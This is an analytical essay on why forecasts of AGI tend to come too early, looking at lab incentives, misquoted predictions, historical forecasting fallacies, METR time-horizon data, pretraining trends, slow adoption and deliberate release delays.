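AGI may miss a forecast date because it turned out to be harder to build than anyone could have known. The forecaster may also have chosen too early a date, out of self-interest or poor reasoning, and the press may have made the date sound more certain than it was. The more of the delay these errors explain, the less of it can be attributed to the lack of a body.

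### What an early date is worth

AI labs spend large sums on computing hardware long before it earns anything, and investors pay more readily if they think AGI is close. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many academics regard the labs' dates as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even the companies' warnings about their products work as advertising, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to run makes everyone else depend on that company.

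Hanna and Bender extend the charge to politics. When President Trump announced Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure programme, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside him and said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender argue that such promises helped motivate both Stargate and the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. Anthropic's official date for powerful AI also comes from a policy document, its March 2025 recommendations to the US government.

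When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained the right to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" until AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording of this clause changed. A 2023 agreement, whose details leaked in December 2024, defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI, and a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. The clause ended in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

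While the clause was in force, it gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it. It gave much less reason to forecast an early date, because a forecast didn't change anyone's payments. The profit test would also have made it hard to declare AGI too soon. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. Greg Brockman said of AGI "I think we're there" four months after the clause had ended.

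The need to raise money is harder to dismiss, but a motive does not show that a forecast is false. A company that sincerely expected AGI in 2027 would also tell its investors so. A better test is to compare forecasters who have something to sell with those who don't, as Todd's scoring roughly does. Superforecasters and the public, who had no AI company to finance, missed by more than the company leaders did, in the opposite direction. The leaders may still have been biased, because a well-informed person whose bias moves a forecast a year earlier can be more accurate than an unbiased person who knows less.

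Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. Their forecasts could therefore be too early even if they are sincere. Older forecasts fit this explanation well. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of public forecasts of human-level AI, the median date among forecasts made since 2000 was 2033 for researchers who work on general intelligence and 2051 for other AI researchers. The optimism seems to have come before the large investments in AGI, since most of these forecasts predate them.

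### From "may" to "will"

Volunteered forecasts may also be earlier than survey answers because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, which is consistent with this explanation. The comparison is rough, since about half of the surveys showed no real difference and the largest gap, 23 years, came from a survey with few comparable statements.

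Reporting can then remove the doubts that the forecaster expressed. One example is Dario Amodei's forecast about programming, which appears in a full transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs on March 10, 2025, he prefaced his forecast that AI would soon write 90% of the code with "I think". He was more guarded about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and judge whether its design was secure.

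Three days later, Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" correctly in its article, but a photo caption had him saying that AI would be writing all code by "this time next year". The next day, *I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern* (Shibu, 2025) opened by saying that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", although he had said only that it "may" write "essentially all" of it. The headline said that AI would take over a crucial part of software engineers' jobs within a year.

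But reporters made only Amodei's twelve-month remark sound firmer than it was. They repeated his missed forecast, the one about 90% of the code, more or less as he had said it.

Amodei's forecast of powerful AI also lost its caveats when others repeated it, including his own company. His 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date but cautioned that it could take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* included both points in its headline, while Barfield's article quoted only the first. Redwood Research shows that in March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay to the government as the source for an unqualified forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two years, three, "maybe four", and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away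 or considerably further. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected it within two years and called this perhaps "his most explicit prediction yet".

Some forecasts therefore look more wrong than they were. Selective quotation can't explain Elon Musk's record, however, since he posts his dates himself.

### Planning one's own project

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. They imagine the steps going well and neglect how long similar projects took other people. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) notes that managers often estimate a project's length well when they are not directly involved in it. The heads of AI labs are directly involved in the work they make forecasts about, so they may be prone to the planning fallacy.

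Todd's rule of thumb is that developments leaders predict within six months take six to 18 months, which is roughly what the planning fallacy would produce. OpenAI's research intern is a counterexample because it arrived on schedule. Too few projects have had target dates to say much more.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress by insight. They think people can predict grind fairly well, but not insight. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a good way to estimate when a proof would come. AI proved it in November 2026. Surveyed AI researchers had expected a result of that kind in the 2050s, so forecasts of progress that depends on insight can be far too late as well as too early.

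Lab leaders mostly forecast by extending measured trends. Amodei told the Council that he and his colleagues had measured how models improved with more computation and data when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000, and forecast that the trend would hold at costs up to $10 billion. He said that in 2019 the same reasoning implied that models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. This method is better than imagining a project going well, because it relies on past results. Its weak point is the final step of forecasting when AGI will arrive, because a trend in model performance does not by itself show what level of performance would count as AGI.

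### First steps

The "first-step fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that a good start leads to the finish. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named it, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it famous. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) writes that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky by carrying on.

Machine translation was the first case. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's account of how researchers solved many problems in the first year and came to feel that a working system was close. They had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the following decade without getting high-quality translation.

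Forecasts about chess followed the same course. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote a chess program, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

The fallacy explains well why those dates were too early, but it doesn't show that the first steps produced no progress. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Dreyfus had called translation AI's "most unequivocal failure", but *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists translating between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus was still writing in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, judged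 Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. That seems right, though Dreyfus could still have been far too pessimistic about later methods.

A modern version of the objection is that language models are a good first step, but more of the same won't produce general intelligence. Barfield reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" unlikely to produce AGI. They may be right and the labs' dates could still be correct, because the labs also change their approaches. For example, building agents and training models on problems with checkable answers both go beyond making text predictors larger.

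### Reading too much into test scores

Mitchell describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the first-step fallacy. Another is to assume that tasks which are easy for people will be easy for machines. A third, which bears on the question of the body, is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain.

The remaining fallacy concerns names. Mitchell takes the term "wishful mnemonic" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may fool himself into thinking that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. By 2021, machines had outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", and headlines announced that computers were getting better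 than humans at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skill. Machines could also do well by "shortcut learning", using statistical patterns in the questions that happened to match the right answers. Such a system fails when the patterns change.

Forecasts can be too early because a forecaster sees test scores rising towards the human level, assumes that the ability in the test's name is rising with them, and expects machines to do the corresponding job soon after. The record in 2025 and 2026 fits this explanation to some extent. Most of the forecasters Todd examined predicted benchmark scores that were too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic about what AI would do in the world. We would expect both errors if high scores come sooner than the abilities they seem to measure.

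Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and read too much into current failures. In 2022, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* responded to a DeepMind executive's boast that "the game is over". It reasonably criticised companies for publishing by press release and leaving their systems' failures in the fine print. It also noted that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic, and concluded that human-level AI was likely decades away. Four years later, AI was proving major theorems. The forecast of decades may still prove right, but the failures the article listed were poor evidence for it.

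### The founders' forecasts

People who distrust current forecasts of general intelligence often quote early predictions by the founders of AI. Muehlhauser checked the original statements and found that several make weaker claims than people commonly think.

Simon's prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including manual work on rough ground and face-to-face services. That reading is too generous, because a comparative advantage only means that it is efficient to leave those jobs to people, which can be true even if machines do every job better. Simon forecast that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, and he was wrong.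 However, he already expected physical work in messy surroundings to stay with people longest.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On any ordinary reading, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

Minsky's most notorious forecast is probably not his, and it shouldn't count as a missed forecast. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article on the robot Shakey, quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article has other errors. Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong, and he wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could travel the moon for months, when according to one historian it could barely get down a straight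 corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that nobody had demonstrated anything to Darrach during his visit.

A genuine quotation may show only part of what someone thought. Mitchell quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes Shannon from a panel discussion that year, where he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success" and might need a new type of computer that would be very hard to invent.

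A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, in more than 50 years, or after 2022.

### Armstrong and Sotala's count

To go beyond anecdotes, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

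Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. This theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off to embarrass them. This theory fit the data better. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

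AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept this. They had read a column as "expert or not" when it recorded how each forecaster had justified the date. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by profession, the clustering largely remained. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of forecasts by researchers working on general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers.

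The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in its cleaned-up version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Whether the old record still applies

All 15 predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong. Someone who treated them as independent trials could apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no successes in 15 trials, the next forecast would have a 1 in 17 chance of being right, or about 6%.

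But the trials are not independent. All 15 failed because human-level AI did not exist by 2012. Until it exists, every forecast that comes due must fail, so the record would look equally bad one year before AGI and a hundred years before. The rule would also give a forecast for 2027 the same 6% chance as one for 2100, which makes no sense. It also matters little that the failed forecasts looked 20 years ahead like the rest, because a 20-year forecast made in 1960 was wrong, while one made in 2010 could still be right. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's database was 2030, and removing duplicates and unsuitable entries did not change it. If AGI arrives around then, their typical forecaster will have been about right.

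Lab leaders also behave differently from the forecasters in the database. Predicting a date 20 years away carries little risk for the forecaster, but Musk and Amodei have named dates one to three years ahead and have already had to answer for some of them. Armstrong and Sotala considered feedback one of the most important conditions for good expert judgment. AI forecasters used to get almost none, but they now get it every few months on benchmarks and revenue, though not on AGI itself.

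The failures of earlier decades show that excitement among experts is poor evidence that general intelligence is near. In 1984, during a boom, McDermott warned that disappointed expectations could bring an "AI winter" in which funding collapsed, and Mitchell dates one to about five years later. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled a similar disappointment at MIT in the 1970s, when simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". Today's systems, though, have gone well beyond demonstrations. They have many paying customers and have produced proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

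The other warning from the past is that forecasters move their dates later. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would far surpass people by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his guess back 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years. Musk's date has also moved later, though over a much shorter span. However, recent cases are the better guide to how much time to add to a forecast. Simon's chess prediction allowed ten years and took 40 to come true, a slippage factor of 4, but Todd's range of one to three comes from people making today's forecasts with today's methods.

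## Missing abilities, scarce inputs and deliberate delay

A forecaster can reason well and still be too early. AI systems may lack an ability the forecaster assumed they would have, labs may run short of data or chips, and customers may be slow to use what the labs have built. A lab or a government may also hold a model back on purpose. Most of these explanations were common in 2024 and 2025 and implied predictions, so events have partly tested them.

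### Learning on the job

Today's models lack continual learning because their weights usually stay fixed in use. Developers keep them fixed partly to save money, since they serve the same weights to many users at once, and a model that learned from each user separately would need separate changes for each. Training on a narrow stream of new experience can also spoil older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In addition, a model that changes every day is no longer the one the developer tested for safety.

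Notes and the record of the session substitute for learning. They share the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, with its instructions and any documents. When the record gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this substitute isn't good enough. He wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them "5/10" at these jobs. His main complaint was that they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

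Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and expecting the next to play Charlie Parker from written instructions. Models did improve within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve these lessons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

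He gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices, and the same odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He also thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, which nobody can check because progress didn't stop.

Two replies published with the essay disagreed about how hard the problem is. A member of the AI 2027 team gave even odds of solving it by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. The first solution might be crude, with developers retraining the model on records of real work every week, and later every day. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that training by reward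 could do the same for a model. Current models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree. He also thought that other weaknesses held models back on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, agents still failed to match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused.

Events have supported Greenblatt on that last point. Agents now do much longer programming tasks than they did in mid-2025, though labs have not given them human-like learning. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. As Willison noted, Karpathy meant agents that someone would hire like an employee or intern, and Karpathy said current agents could not do that job. Eleven months later OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which still needs supervision.

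Both of Patel's bets are still open, and the missing ability probably matters more now than when he wrote. Notes may be enough for a one-day task, but they are a poor replacement for six months of learning how a company works. Agents are only now becoming capable enough for the lack of such learning to be the main difference between them and an employee. In December 2025 Patel added that labs were spending heavily to build particular skills into models before release, which would be pointless if a system that could learn skills by itself were close (reposted by Grilo (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). The spending is decent evidence of what the labs expected in the short term, but a company with customers today would want those skills anyway.

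The lack of continual learning can therefore explain why very capable models still fall short of some definitions of AGI. Adding a body would not automatically solve this, because a robot controlled by a model with fixed weights would not retain what it learned during the day either.

### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. Over 100 steps, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An agent can therefore look almost perfect in a short demonstration and still fail most long jobs, so anyone who judged by the demonstration would expect digital workers too soon.

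The same arithmetic also gives a reason to expect rapid progress. An agent that makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of its steps has even odds of completing about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do. At an error rate of 1%, that length is 69 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake in 0.1%.

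METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using a method described in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the human task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at the 50% level means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the model may work much faster.

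The choice of success level makes a big difference. For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, METR's original estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or 44 minutes. The actual estimate was lower, so GPT-5 must also have failed some fairly short tasks because they were hard for it, not only because random slips added up. An employer who needed four jobs in five done properly could have trusted it with less than half an hour's work. This largely explains why agents did not transform companies in 2025 in the way Sam Altman had said they might.

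Horizons have grown quickly since then, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, reported a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. But METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had only estimated, not measured, the human time for 26 of those. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

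Even researchers who worked with these data underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had retracted the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), explaining that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

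METR published results on new and harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's forecast looks close to the 27-hour figure, but the two refer to different sets of tasks.

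Models did worse where the work called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so they are behind on this kind of work, though perhaps not permanently.

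The writer Ramez Naam thinks that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares them with records that OpenAI and Google published of their own staff's use of agents. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's estimate for its real research work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

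Part of the gap probably arises because some real requests are vague, badly specified or impossible, while benchmark designers remove such tasks. If 15% of the requests at a company were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's other figures suggest something like this is happening. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. If compounding errors were the only problem, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 50% horizon of about 37 minutes and would rarely finish a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents instead fail many short tasks but complete a surprising number of long ones.

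Naam's comparison is still a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's trend to AGI. The 50% horizon seems to be around two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, while the best public models reach 27 hours on METR's tasks. If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the horizon on the tests, and both double every 3.6 months, real work is about a year behind. Naam thinks the lag is worse than that, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

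### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, has long defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. By this standard, a program that needs an enormous amount of practice may be skilled without being very intelligent. Joscha Bach similarly complains that models have to take in the whole internet first. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar kinds of cases.

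They are right that models train on far more text than a person could read. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years to get through a trillion words, and developers train models on several trillion. Someone who thinks this inefficiency is fundamental would expect models to do well only on problems that resemble their training data.

That expectation has not held up well. AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so its training data could not have contained the proofs. It also does well on ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's organisation designed to resist memorisation. Models therefore have a general ability to solve new problems, whatever else they lack.

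Greenblatt's reply to Patel suggests how models could get so far despite learning inefficiently. Developers can build thousands of practice problems and spend a huge amount of computation on each lesson. They need to do this only once, because every copy of the model then has the skill. A model can therefore be useful even if it needs the equivalent of 7,600 years of human training, since it can serve millions of people afterwards.

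The method works best where practice is easy and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, and that these three mostly covered programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's results in November showed the same pattern. If models generalised as people do, we would expect a system that can do research mathematics to be better at telling a good experiment from a bad one.

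So poor generalisation has become an explanation for uneven progress more than for slow progress. It should delay AGI most in fields where examples are few or feedback takes years, such as choosing a research direction, managing an organisation, or controlling a robot, for which recorded movements are lacking. Patel expected it to delay AI's use of ordinary computer programs too, because nobody had a large collection of recordings of people using them. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. But by the end of 2025, AI had exceeded forecasters' expectations on OSWorld, the computer-use test.

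### Data, chips and power

Between 2020 and 2024 the standard way to get a better model was to train a larger one on more text. In 2024 and 2025 many people began to doubt that this still worked. Labs had used much of the good text on the internet, and the next models were very expensive. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that labs had done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that progress had not included any very large jumps. Progress was still somewhat faster than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

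Pretraining figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show what was happening. Pretraining is the text-prediction phase of training, and a model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, so lower is better. Each lab uses its own test text, so the two labs' figures can't be compared with each other.

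Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The doubters were therefore right to see a slowdown but wrong to conclude that models would stop improving, because most of the gains in those years came from the second phase of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data from OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the numbers for several OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

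| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. GPT-4.5, a larger model meant to show the value of scale, predicted text better than all three but was less capable than o1. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model in 2024 and early 2025 had identical text-prediction losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

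Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is a small sample. The curve for Anthropic's models also steepened in 2026, so the acceleration is less likely to be purely an artifact. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much, so the faster fall in loss is weak evidence about how soon AGI will come.

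Patel wrote in 2025 that the computation used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limited supplies of chips, electricity and money would prevent this growth from continuing beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better training methods. He concluded that AGI would probably come this decade or else take much longer.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weakens that argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that this count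 includes the reward phase. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Greenblatt had expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, and he estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 300 times as many. If his estimate is even roughly right, algorithms could still improve a lot before they become as efficient as a brain.

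A chip shortage could still slow the labs down. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, to generate training data and to let models practise on problems. But no slowdown has shown up so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress there had doubled. Mowshowitz's summary of it, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The main reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

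### Slow adoption

A model may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. This distinction is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged buildings and work around them, which took decades. On this view, AI's effects will arrive later than forecast even when forecasts of its abilities are right.

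The distinction between what AI can do and how widely it is used matters most for economic definitions of AGI. An evaluator can run a benchmark in a day, but testing whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter, would mean comparing them at a large share of all paid jobs. In practice people look for signs in employment, productivity and GDP, which change only after companies have bought the systems, reorganised the work and satisfied their regulators. The charter's standard depends only on whether AI could do the work better, not on whether anyone uses it, so anyone who waits for the economic statistics will date AGI too late. Relying on benchmarks instead will probably date it too early.

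Several of the lab leaders' forecasts were about how AI would be used, including Altman's remark on agents joining the workforce and Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of the code. Programmers at a bank may have been unable to use the best coding agents in September 2025 for reasons unrelated to the agents.

Patel rejected this explanation. He wrote that large companies were holding back because it is hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not because their managers were too "stodgy". One way to test this is to look at organisations that have no reluctance to adopt AI. Agents should already be doing most of the work there if adoption is the obstacle, but not if the models lack the ability.

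OpenAI is about as close as one can get to such an organisation. Its staff have early access to its best models, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computation a day on coding agents. Even there, agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, though they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Patel's explanation fits this case better, because slow adoption can't be why OpenAI's own agents still need help, even if it may partly explain why AI has had so little effect on GDP.

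Demand doesn't look weak from the outside either, since by July the labs' revenue had reached the level forecast for the end of 2026. Customers pay for useful systems well before those systems can replace a worker.

### Deliberate delay

Labs have held back models on purpose for years. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and it spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In 2026 the US government also intervened. Delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay its construction, so a forecast that AGI will exist by some date can come true inside a lab before the public hears of it.

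OpenAI did extra safety testing before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The testing affected when customers could use the model, but the model already existed. The US government had intervened more forcefully in June. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, so customers lost access for 19 days. Both models had already been on the market, so withdrawing them could not have delayed when a forecast about what AI can do came true.

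Anthropic's figures show how far a model's release can lag behind its construction. According to 机器之心, an internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's capability index, and one from November scored 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to the public in early December, scored 179.4. Outsiders who judge by released models are therefore at least two months behind, and would have been even without government intervention.

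*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. The delay is "at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

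The postponement is short compared with the forecast periods. Anthropic's official forecast of March 2025 put powerful AI about 23 months away. If postponing the training run delayed powerful AI by six weeks, the slippage factor would be about 1.06. The effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, or larger if other labs do the same.

The line between releasing a model and building one is also becoming less clear, because labs now use their newest models to build the next ones. Amodei has proposed, and Kaplan supports, a cooling-off period in which a lab would wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for research on AI capabilities. This would also delay the construction of the model's successors.

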